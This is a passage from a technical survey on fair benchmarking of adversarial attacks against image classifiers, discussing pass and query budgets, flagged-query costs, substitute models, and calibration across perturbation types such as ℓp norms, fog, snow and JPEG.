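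That search uses passes too. For example, trying ten combinations with 30 trials each, on 100 tuning images with 200 passes per image, takes 10 × 30 × 100 × 200 = 6 million passes. This adds 600 passes per image for a test set of 10,000 images, or 6,000 for a test set of 1,000, which is three times AttackBench's limit. A comparison between a tuned attack and an untuned one should include these passes or give both attacks the same allowance for tuning.

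### What a pass costs

AttackBench counts a forward pass and a backward pass equally. Its own timings suggest that this is roughly fair for at least one network. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in ℓ2, AdvLib's FMN took about 275 seconds with 999 forward and 999 backward passes. AdvLib's FAB took about 288 seconds with 360 forward and 1,619 backward passes. If $f$ and $b$ are the times for one pass of each kind and the attacks' other calculations take no time, then

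$$999f+999b\approx 275,\qquad 360f+1619b\approx 288,$$

which makes $b$ about 1.2 times $f$.

Other work suggests a larger difference. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass of the fast gradient sign method with a linear regression that estimates the gradient from values inside the network, taken during the forward pass. The paper reports 532% higher throughput, or about 6.3 times as many images in the same time, while keeping much of the original attack's strength. By AttackBench's count, cutting two passes to one would only double the speed. The results come from different networks and software, so they do not establish how long a backward pass takes in general. AttackBench reports forward and backward passes separately, so readers can weight them to suit their own hardware.

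Even a single forward pass does not always require the same amount of computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, measured how much the values inside a CIFAR-10 network change from one PGD step to the next. The changes soon became small and shrank at different rates in different layers. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, therefore recalculates only the parts that have changed by more than a chosen threshold and reuses earlier results for the rest. Reused results would normally block the gradient, so the attack substitutes an approximate one.

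Suppose a network has ten layers that each require the same computation, and the budget allows 100 forward layer computations. Ordinary PGD can take ten steps. An attack that computes all ten layers in its first four steps and only four layers in each later step can take 19. Hou and colleagues report stronger attacks than existing methods with equal computation, and adversarial training of comparable quality with 30% of the original computation. AttackBench's wrapper would count each of the 19 steps as a full pass. A fair comparison of such attacks requires a smaller unit of computation, such as the arithmetic operation.

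Running time is a poor substitute for counting passes, because it also depends on how a library handles batches of images. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, Foolbox's basic iterative method took 692 seconds and AdvLib's PGD took 282, although their pass counts were nearly identical. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, the two took 10.2 and 10.0 seconds. The gap in the batched runs probably arose because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own ε, which the line search needs.

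### Accuracy at every step of an attack

Measuring accuracy at a single limit, such as 2,000 passes, gives one point on a curve of accuracy against computation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) instead recorded what happened at every step of PGD. Durgule trained a small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and measured robust accuracy in ℓ∞ with 20 steps and three restarts.

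| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule then tracked the loss during a single PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. The loss rose similarly for the two adversarially trained networks, and their average final losses differed by only 0.052. Since their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 are almost 60 percentage points apart, he concludes that loss curves do not reliably show how robust a network is.

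However, the comparison mixes two perturbation budgets. The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies are only 2.3 points apart, so one would expect similar curves. The result shows that a test at 0.1 provides little information about accuracy at 0.2, but it does not show that loss curves are misleading when the budgets match.

This objection does not affect his evidence about gradient directions. He measured how closely the gradients at successive steps pointed the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. Early in the attack, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The two networks are almost equally robust at ε = 0.1, so consistent gradient directions are a poor indicator of robustness even within one budget.

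Durgule finds that the number of steps before an image first fails separates the networks most clearly. This is convincing for the ordinary network, which usually fails at the first step, but less so for the other two. Based on the table, about 85% of correctly classified images survive at ε = 0.1 in one network and 89% in the other, even with three restarts. Most images in both should therefore last all 20 steps, so the distributions can differ substantially only in the minority that fail.

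The number of steps to failure is still worth recording because it shows how accuracy depends on computation. The share of images that have not failed by step 5 is the accuracy under five-step PGD, if the step size stays the same and the attack keeps its first success. One 20-step run therefore gives the result for every shorter run, much as a minimum-norm attack gives robust accuracy at every ε. If accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps. If accuracy has levelled off, the attack may have had enough steps, but it may also have stalled because its gradients are useless.

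## Black-box attacks compared under equal query limits

Comparisons of black-box attacks limit queries instead of passes through the model, because each query to an online service costs money, takes time or risks detection. Researchers count how many images each attack succeeds on within the limit. The result depends on ε, how much information the service returns, what the attacker already has and how the researchers count failures.

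### What one query buys

Square Attack uses the classifier's output scores to guide a random search. Its ℓ∞ version first adds a random pattern that moves pixel values up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square patch at random, redraws the changes inside it and submits the new image. The attack keeps the new patch if it reduces the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, for example from 0.40 to 0.37, and otherwise restores the old one. Each proposed patch uses one query, even if the attack rejects it.

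HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, has to manage with labels. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original in rounds:

1. Use binary search to find the point between the current image and the original where the label changes. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the line's length.
2. Submit $n$ copies of the image at that point, each shifted slightly in a random direction $u_i$. Set $\phi_i$ to +1 if the network gets the copy wrong and −1 if it gets it right. The average
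$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i u_i$$
estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Take a step in that direction, and start again from the new image.

Most of the queries go to the second step, because each label gives only a yes or a no. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran HopSkipJump against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier. The attack took a median of 1,752 queries to reduce the median ℓ2 distance to 10, and 93% of its queries only checked which side of the boundary an image was on. On a 224-by-224 photograph, a distance of 10 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 6.6/255.

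Seeing a model's scores helps an attacker a great deal. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, compares attacks that see scores with attacks that see only the predicted label, when both aim at a chosen wrong class. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while attacks that saw all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them.

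Many real services fall between these extremes and return scores for only the most likely classes. The survey found just one attack designed for this case. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to it, assuming that the service returns only the top score. Their adaptation easily beat the earlier attack but mostly did worse than SignFlip, which uses only labels. An attacker can always ignore the score, so returning it cannot make a classifier safer. The adaptation's lower success rate reflects how little work has gone into attacks for this setting.

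### Success depends on ε and on the number of queries

The success rate of a black-box attack is a function of two limits. Let $d_i(Q)$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack has found for image $i$ after $Q$ queries. For $N$ images, the success rate is

$$S(\varepsilon,Q)=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{i:d_i(Q)\le\varepsilon\}\big|.$$

Suppose HopSkipJump reaches an ℓ2 distance of 40 on some image after 100 queries, 18 after 500, 9 after 2,000 and 6 after 10,000. The attack then succeeds within 2,000 queries at ε = 10 and within 500 at ε = 20, so a query count is meaningless without an ε. The same applies to the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack. Its inventors used more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, but Debenedetti and colleagues needed a median of only 4,555 to reach their looser target.

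A fair comparison fixes either ε or the number of queries $Q$ and plots the success rate against the other. Fixing ε shows how many queries each attack needs. Fixing $Q$ shows how the success rate changes with ε, and subtracting that rate from 100% gives the accuracy remaining under attack, if $N$ includes every test image. HopSkipJump is a minimum-norm attack, so one run gives results for every ε and every $Q$ up to the query limit. Square Attack works within a fixed ε, so it needs a separate run for each value.

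*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested both dependences on a large scale. It covers 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks, with 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At ε = 1/255, no score-based attack broke more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES, which estimates gradients from random samples, broke 79% and every other score-based attack broke 100%, so a comparison at that budget could not have ranked most of them.

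For decision-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues plot the mean squared difference between the original and altered images against the number of queries. This shows how the attacks progress, but a few images with very large perturbations can dominate the mean. Reporting the share of images whose perturbation is within a stated ε would avoid this problem and put score-based and decision-based attacks on the same scale.

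The choice of test images seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues drew five different sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with one photograph per class, and the ranking of the attacks stayed consistent.

### Counting failures and exhausted limits

Papers often summarise an attack by its average number of queries, which can favour the weaker attack. Suppose two attacks are each run on ten images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Attack X breaks five images with 100 queries each and fails on the rest. Attack Y breaks the same five with 100 queries each and four more with 4,000 each. Averaged over the images each attack breaks, X uses 100 queries and Y about 1,833, so X looks better even though it breaks four fewer images.

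| Summary | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at 100 queries | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate at 4,000 queries | 50% | 90% |
| Average queries over successes | 100 | 1,833 |
| Median queries over successes | 100 | 100 |
| Average over all images, failures counted as 10,000 | 5,050 | 2,650 |
| All queries divided by number of successes | 10,100 | 2,944 |

Attack Y does at least as well as attack X on every image, so it has broken at least as many images at every query limit. X looks 18 times as efficient when queries are averaged over successes, but only because Y's average includes four difficult images that X never broke. The median over successes doesn't show the difference between the attacks at all.

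An image that survives to the limit should stay in the data as a failure at every limit up to that one. Its true cost is "more than 10,000", which is neither 10,000 nor infinity. The success curve handles this correctly, since it needs to know only which images the attack had broken by each point. If someone wants a single number, the average with failures counted at the limit is the area above that curve. Writing $q_i$ for the queries that image $i$ needs,

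$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(q_i,Q)=\int_0^{Q}\big(1-S(\varepsilon,q)\big)\,dq.$$

This average depends on $Q$, so it is comparable only between attacks with the same limit. Images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack take 0 queries. As with critical ε, evaluators must state whether the average includes them.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, include the queries used on failed attempts by dividing an attack's total queries by the number of images it broke. With a limit of 4,000 queries per image, AutoZOOM, a score-based attack, broke 7.5% of images on an adversarially trained MNIST network. It used 3,755 queries per image tried, but 50,102 per image broken.

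An average over successes would have looked completely different. If every failure used all 4,000 queries, failures account for about 3,700 of the 3,755 queries per image, which leaves only about 730 for each success. The same calculation for an ordinary MNIST network, where AutoZOOM broke 91.3% of images, gives about 1,230. By that measure the adversarially trained network would seem the easier target, even though it resisted 92.5% of the attacks. (The attacks on the ordinary network also had to reach a chosen wrong class, which is harder.)

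An attack can lower its queries per success by giving up early. When the limit drops from 10,000 queries to 1,000, Y breaks only five images, but its queries per success fall from 2,944 to 1,100. The measure is sensible for an attacker who wants any five errors with as few queries as possible. It is misleading for someone estimating robust accuracy, since the four images that Y no longer breaks are just as vulnerable as before.

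Papers still commonly emphasize average results. Suwandi and Yin (2026) claim in *GRAPE* that their search method speeds up black-box attacks 5.4-fold on average. To interpret such a figure, a reader has to know whether the competing methods succeeded on the same images and how the average counts failed attacks.

### The cost of a substitute model

A transfer attack can appear to need almost no resources when measured by query count, because a success takes one query. But it also needs a substitute network, which requires training data and computation and must somewhat resemble the target.

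Research on transfer attacks usually assumes that the attacker can easily get suitable training data. Many of the attacks in the 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues assume a substitute model trained on the same data as the target, or on data from the same source. Suya and colleagues point out that an attacker is more likely to have plenty of loosely similar images from the internet, but they found no published attacks for that case. They also cite evidence that attacks succeed considerably less often when the substitute's training data overlaps less with the target's.

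An attacker without suitable data can try to copy the target model by training on its outputs, but that takes queries too. The survey cites a method that needs at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. That averages 40,000 queries per image if the attacker targets 100 images, and 400 if the attacker targets 10,000, which is still more than some query-based attacks need.

The computation is also easy to overlook because it consists of passes through the attacker's own network. Suya and colleagues compared 11 transfer attacks on ImageNet classifiers, first with 100 iterations each and then with 30 minutes for each batch of five images. The attacks ranked differently under the two limits. One attack did slightly worse than another after equal numbers of iterations, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better when both had equal time. The faster attack's success rate rose from below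 20% at 40 iterations, a customary stopping point, to nearly 80% with more iterations.

The attacker cannot easily tell when to stop. In the same experiments, the images fooled all the substitutes almost immediately, but success against the target kept rising long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten iterations even though the loss on the substitutes continued to grow. Finding the best stopping point would require queries to the target.

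Hybrid attacks combine the two approaches. In 2019, Suya and colleagues used a group of substitute models to prepare a candidate image, then submitted it to the target model. If it failed, they started a score-based attack from that image instead of the original photograph. The table shows the effect on AutoZOOM, a score-based attack. For ordinary networks, the goal was to make the network predict the least likely class, while for adversarially trained networks any misclassification counted as success.

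| Target network | Success from original | Success from candidate | Queries per success from original | Queries per success from candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 7.5% | 7.5% | 50,102 | 49,776 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 64.3% | 65.3% | 2,632 | 2,532 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |

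On ImageNet, only 3.4% of candidates fooled the target directly, but they still made better starting points. The stated ImageNet limit of 10,000 queries per image cannot be right for these averages. The savings almost disappeared on the adversarially trained networks because the substitutes were trained normally. When Suya and colleagues switched to adversarially trained substitutes for CIFAR-10, direct transfers to the adversarially trained target rose from 10.1% to 40.7%, and the saving in queries rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Against the normally trained target, however, the same switch reduced direct transfers from 63.6% to 18.4%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may therefore choose the wrong substitute.

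Comparisons are unfair when only one attack has substitute models. An earlier paper introduced ODS-RGF, which uses substitutes to choose its search directions, and showed that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses none. For the 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four substitutes by trying transferred images first and running Square Attack only where those failed.

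| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack without substitutes | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF with four substitutes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer from four substitutes | 100% | 117 |

The substitute models improved the results far more than the new search method did. The same caution applies to the rankings in *BlackboxBench*, because the attacks that Zheng and colleagues rank first, CISA among decision-based attacks and MCG among score-based ones, both use substitutes. For an attacker who has no substitute, the relevant rankings are those of attacks that rely on random search, where Square Attack comes first among the score-based attacks and RayS among the decision-based ones.

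### Queries that cost more than others

Query limits usually treat all queries as equal. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for classifiers that filter out forbidden material. If the filter lets an image through, the query has cost the attacker very little. If it flags the image, the operator may restrict or close the account. They write the total cost as

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

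where $c_0$ is the basic price of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the additional price of a flagged one. To test existing attacks on ImageNet, they treated the correct class of each photograph as the forbidden one. The table gives median queries to reach a median distance of 10 in ℓ2 or 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
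| ℓ2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half of each attack's queries were flagged, but the share alone is a poor guide to the number flagged. In ℓ∞, RayS had a larger flagged share than HopSkipJump but about a seventh as many flagged queries.

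An attack can reduce its flagged queries by making more ordinary ones. Suppose the boundary lies at one of 1,024 equally likely positions on a line. Binary search finds it with ten queries, about five of them flagged. Moving one position at a time from the permitted side takes about 512 queries on average, but only the last is flagged. If a flagged query counts as $c$ ordinary ones, the two methods have the same total when $5+5c\approx 511+c$, or when $c$ is about 127. Below that, binary search has the lower total.

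Debenedetti and colleagues changed several attacks along these lines and reduced flagged queries by factors of 1.5 to 7.3. For RayS, the reduction was by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, but the modified attack made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. The saving carried over from the laboratory to a deployed commercial detector of explicit images, where the modified RayS reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.2 compared with the original.

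HopSkipJump benefited much less. Its flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that the trade is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs around 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. Their example is the social network X, which limits users to 2,400 posts a day and suspends them after roughly 5 to 10 violations. Suppose an attacker needs a new account after every 10 flagged posts or 2,400 unflagged ones. In a modified HopSkipJump attack, 100 flagged queries would then use up 10 accounts, and the million unflagged queries made alongside them would use up about 400.

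Under their assumptions, one flagged query costs as much as 240 unflagged ones. For HopSkipJump in ℓ2, the original attack therefore costs 953 × 240 + 799, or the equivalent of about 230,000 unflagged queries. With the smallest changes that Debenedetti and colleagues report, the modified attack makes about 635 flagged and 280,000 unflagged queries, equivalent to about 432,000 unflagged queries. It costs nearly twice as much as the original, even though fewer of its queries are flagged. The example probably overstates the cost of unflagged posts, because an attacker could wait for the daily limit to reset instead of opening another account.

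Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that adjust to any cost ratio, and report total costs up to 40% lower than those of existing methods. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, casts doubt on whether these savings are enough, arguing that even a few hundred flagged queries would alert a defender. If so, the limit that matters is a small number of flagged queries, and a weighted total would understate how hard the attack is.

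No single weighting of flagged queries relative to other queries fits all services. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend publishing the total and flagged query counts separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Where a query limit should come from

A query limit describes a real attacker if it is based on the attacked service's fees, rate limits or threshold for closing an account. The customary limit of 10,000 queries per image rarely is. Under the rules in Salmani and colleagues' example, one account would need more than four days to make 10,000 posts, even if none were flagged. If half were flagged, the account would last for about 20 posts.

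For other targets, a limit of 10,000 queries is far too low. A classifier may run on hardware that the attacker owns, such as a phone, with its weights locked in a protected part of the chip. The attacker sees only outputs but can request as many as the device will compute. A limit on computing time would suit this case better, and it can change how attacks rank. In label-only tests by Suya and colleagues, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which models the classifier's responses to choose each query, beat RayS at small numbers of queries, but RayS was much better when the two were given equal running time.

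Robust accuracy is defined without a query limit. If a label-only attack breaks 20% of images within 10,000 queries, the 80% survival rate reflects the difficulty of the search rather than the model's robust accuracy. Gradient attacks break nearly every image on an ordinary network, so the query limit hides the model's weakness. Zheng and colleagues likewise found images that PGD broke but NES either failed to break or needed far more queries to break.

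Extending the query limit is a simple way to check whether it affected the score. In a 2019 study, Suya and colleagues raised AutoZOOM's limit from 2,000 to 4,000 queries and found 17.2% more adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 25.4% more on MNIST. As with PGD steps, if success is still rising at the last query, the limit partly determined the score, but a flat curve may only mean that the search is stuck. Croce and colleagues more than halved one defence's measured accuracy by adding restarts to Square Attack, as described earlier. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because Square Attack can find errors where gradients mislead other attacks.

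Query counts hardly measure an attack's strength when the model is very weak. In 2023, Suya and colleagues found in one test that Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback, so random noise was enough for those images. They recommend comparing attacks in harder conditions, with a smaller ε, an adversarially trained model or a specific wrong class that the attack must produce.

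Even a realistic query limit per image can underestimate an attacker who can choose which images to attack. In the 2019 experiments, the easiest tenth of the ImageNet photographs that needed a search took 1,522 queries each on average, compared with 14,828 over all images. Suya and colleagues used the target's scores for the transferred candidates to partly predict which images would need few queries. When they attacked images in the predicted order on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ten further errors took 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order. The relevant limit is on the whole batch for a spammer who needs any ten pictures to get through a filter, but on the individual image for someone who must get one particular picture through.

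## Comparing perturbations of different kinds

Equal limits on passes and queries make two attacks comparable only if both search the same set of perturbations. An ℓ∞ attack and an ℓ2 attack search different sets, and an image that has been rotated or overlaid with snow may lie far outside both. Researchers have tried to put such changes on a common scale by matching their geometry, their perceptual distance or how much they degrade the performance of reference models.

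### Matching by geometry

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, each allow changes that the other excludes. A classifier can therefore be robust to every change within one budget and still fail on a change within the other.

For any change $\delta$ to an image with $d$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\|\delta\|_2\le\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

This allows one-way conversions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4, so a proof of robustness at 0.5 in ℓ2 also covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5/55.4, or 2.3/255. A proof at 8/255 in ℓ∞ covers only 8/255 in ℓ2, which is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The conversions lose even more at higher resolution, since $\sqrt{d}$ is 388 for a 224-by-224 photograph.

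Another option is to choose budgets whose sets of allowed perturbations have equal volume. When $d$ is large, the ℓ2 budget with the same volume as an ℓ∞ budget of ε is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2d/(\pi e)}$, or 0.84 for 8/255 on CIFAR-10. But the two sets barely overlap, so equal volume doesn't give attackers similar options. A random perturbation from the ℓ∞ set has an ℓ2 size of about 1.0, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget, and one from the ℓ2 set changes about 120 pixel values by more than 8/255.

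### Changes without a common unit

Many changes that leave a picture recognisable have no natural size in any norm. If an image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The ℓ∞ size of the change is 1, the largest possible, yet the picture looks the same.

Attacks on real photographs have budgets in different units. A spatial attack moves pixels, so its budget is a distance or an angle. A colour attack replaces colours with nearby ones, and its budget limits the shift in colour. A patch attack can change pixels freely inside a small region, and its budget is the region's area. A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 values and can have an ℓ2 size of 8.7, but the attacker can't change anything outside it. Simulated snow has a budget for the intensity of the flakes, and no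 formula converts that intensity into degrees of rotation.

### Matching by perceptual distance

A perceptual distance could provide a common unit for comparing different kinds of perturbation. The widely used LPIPS distance runs two images through a trained network such as AlexNet and compares the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. To match two attacks, a researcher would choose a target distance and find the perturbation size at which each attack reaches it.

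In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) show why the norm alone is not enough to tell whether a perturbation preserves an image's class. They altered an ImageNet photograph of rose hips in four ways, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours left the fruit recognisable, but the fourth change turned the photograph into a picture of another class. Because all four changes are the same size, an ℓ∞ budget can't allow the first three and exclude the fourth.

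They also point out that perceptual distances based on neural networks are open to adversarial attack. An attacker with an LPIPS budget computed using AlexNet could look for a change that is obvious to people but has a small LPIPS distance, so the match between budgets would depend on AlexNet's weaknesses. Their alternative, Projected Displacement, takes the directions from an image towards training images of other classes and measures how far a change moves the image along any of them. Random noise points in none of these directions, so it can be large and still count as a small threat. They report that the measure separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a network-based distance tuned on human judgements. But the budget depends on which training images are available.

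### Matching by damage to reference models

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, avoided measuring the images at all. They treated two attacks as equally strong if networks trained to resist them lose equal accuracy. They used eight attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Most of their experiments used ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The calibration works as follows:

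1. Train a ResNet-50 against one attack at several sizes, each double the last.
2. Attack all these networks at a given ε and record the highest accuracy. This is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA, for that attack and size.
3. Start the range of sizes where the attack hardly matters, with accuracy within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary network reaches on clean images. End it where accuracy drops below 25% or the images start to confuse people.
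4. From this range, pick the six sizes whose ATAs are closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale.

Robustness should be tested at a range of perturbation sizes because results at a single size can mislead. One network trained against ℓ2 perturbations seemed to resist elastic warping at small sizes but failed at large ones. The group's earlier *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), which tested 32 attacks of five types, recommended a wide range for this reason.

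The table gives the fourth and sixth calibrated sizes for seven of the attacks. The sizes are in each attack's own units.

| Attack | Fourth size | ATA | Sixth size | ATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 8 | 66.9% | 32 | 12.9% |
| ℓ2 | 1,200 | 72.6% | 4,800 | 19.9% |
| Elastic | 4 | 75.6% | 16 | 22.5% |
| JPEG | 0.5 | 72.8% | 2 | 1.1% |
| Fog | 2,048 | 68.4% | 8,192 | 64.7% |
| Snow | 2 | 65.6% | 8 | 41.2% |
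| Gabor | 400 | 66.2% | 1,600 | 14.6% |

The attacks match fairly well at the fourth size, with accuracies within 10 points of one another. They don't match at the sixth, where JPEG eliminates nearly all accuracy but fog is hardly more harmful than at the fourth. Either networks can learn to classify images correctly despite this fog, or the attack is poor at finding harmful fog.

The CIFAR-10 calibration also gives a rough conversion between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. ATA is 71.3% at 8/255 in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it is 79.6% at a size of 0.63 and 67.3% at 1.25. Interpolation gives an equally damaging ℓ2 size of about 1.0, twice the usual 0.5. MadryLab's figures, given earlier, are consistent with this: robust accuracy was about 53% at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and also at 1.0 in ℓ2 for the network trained at that size. Published accuracies on CIFAR-10 therefore tend to be higher in ℓ2 than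 in ℓ∞ partly because the usual ℓ2 budget allows less damaging perturbations.

### Unforeseen attacks

Kang and colleagues used the calibrated sizes to test networks against attacks that they had not met in training. The score for an attack $A$ is the network's total accuracy over the six sizes as a percentage of the references' total:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

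mUAR is the mean UAR over the ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. The UAR formula divides one total by another, so small perturbation sizes carry the most weight. For ℓ∞, the three smallest sizes make up two thirds of the denominator.

They trained 48 networks and attacked each with 200 steps towards a random wrong class. The table shows some of the results for ImageNet-100.

| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR in ℓ∞ | mUAR |
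|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ at 16 and ℓ2 at 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score by 17 points but lowered mUAR by almost 5. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have shown steady improvement. ℓ2 training transferred better to the other attacks, and adding ℓ∞ training to it doubled the computation with almost no gain. Methods that don't use adversarial examples also helped a little. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy.

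Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the 2019 paper around a larger benchmark, also called ImageNet-UA, and tested models released as late as 2023. The new benchmark has 19 attacks outside the usual norms, eight of which form the core: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, wood grain, glitches, coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope") and pixelation. Each attack runs PGD on the settings of an effect instead of on pixels. In the wood grain attack, for example, PGD adjusts the inputs to a pattern of rings laid over the picture.

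The new benchmark drops the reference models. Its score, UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracy against the eight attacks, each at one medium size. This takes less compute, but one attack can now decide a ranking. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations scores 13.9% and one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations scores 10.0%, which Kaufmann and colleagues take as evidence for ℓ2 training. The whole difference comes from the JPEG attack, against which the ℓ2 network scores 39.7% and the ℓ∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. First place also depends on a single attack. DINOv2, a large model pretrained on unlabelled images, leads with 27.7%, ahead of an adversarially trained vision transformer with 25.8%. Without the kaleidoscope attack, the transformer would lead with 28.3% to DINOv2's 25.1%.

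A broader result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a difference of a few percentage points. ConvNeXt-V2-large, an ordinary modern network, has 0% accuracy at 4/255 in ℓ∞, but its UA2 of 19.2% is higher than that of both robust ResNet-50s. Progress in ordinary image classification has therefore brought some resistance to the effects UA2 measures, but none to ℓ∞ changes.

### When the reference model is weak

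Matching attack budgets by damage assumes that the reference networks are about as robust as networks can be. Suppose a network keeps 40% accuracy against some attack, and the best achievable is 80%. The network should score 50, but if the reference's training went badly and it also keeps only 40%, the network scores 100. The attack also looks stronger than it is, so calibration sets its budget too low. This can happen in practice; Kang and colleagues had trouble training CIFAR-10 networks against large ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes and left those runs out.

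A weak attack causes the opposite error, because it makes the reference look too robust. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports a clear case on MNIST. A network trained in ℓ∞ at ε = 0.3 had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an ℓ∞ attack cannot raise them past 0.3. An ℓ2 attack can raise a few of them to 1, which affects the network, but the gradient at 0 is also 0, so it does not direct PGD toward this change. The network kept high accuracy against gradient-based ℓ2 attacks, but its accuracy fell to 11.3% when Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that need no gradients.

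Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone seemed genuinely robust, which is reassuring for reference networks that each face a single attack. Kang and colleagues checked their reference networks with new random seeds and with 50 steps instead of 200, and the results barely changed. Neither check would reveal masked gradients, but an attack that doesn't use gradients would, and it would also help explain the odd result for fog.

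### MultiRobustBench

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) also used reference models, but in a more fine-grained way. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 sizes each: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, two JPEG attacks, two spatial attacks, a colour attack and changes within an LPIPS budget. For every type and size, they trained three ResNet-18 networks against exactly that attack. The competitiveness ratio is a defended network's accuracy divided by the average accuracy of these three networks, multiplied by 100.

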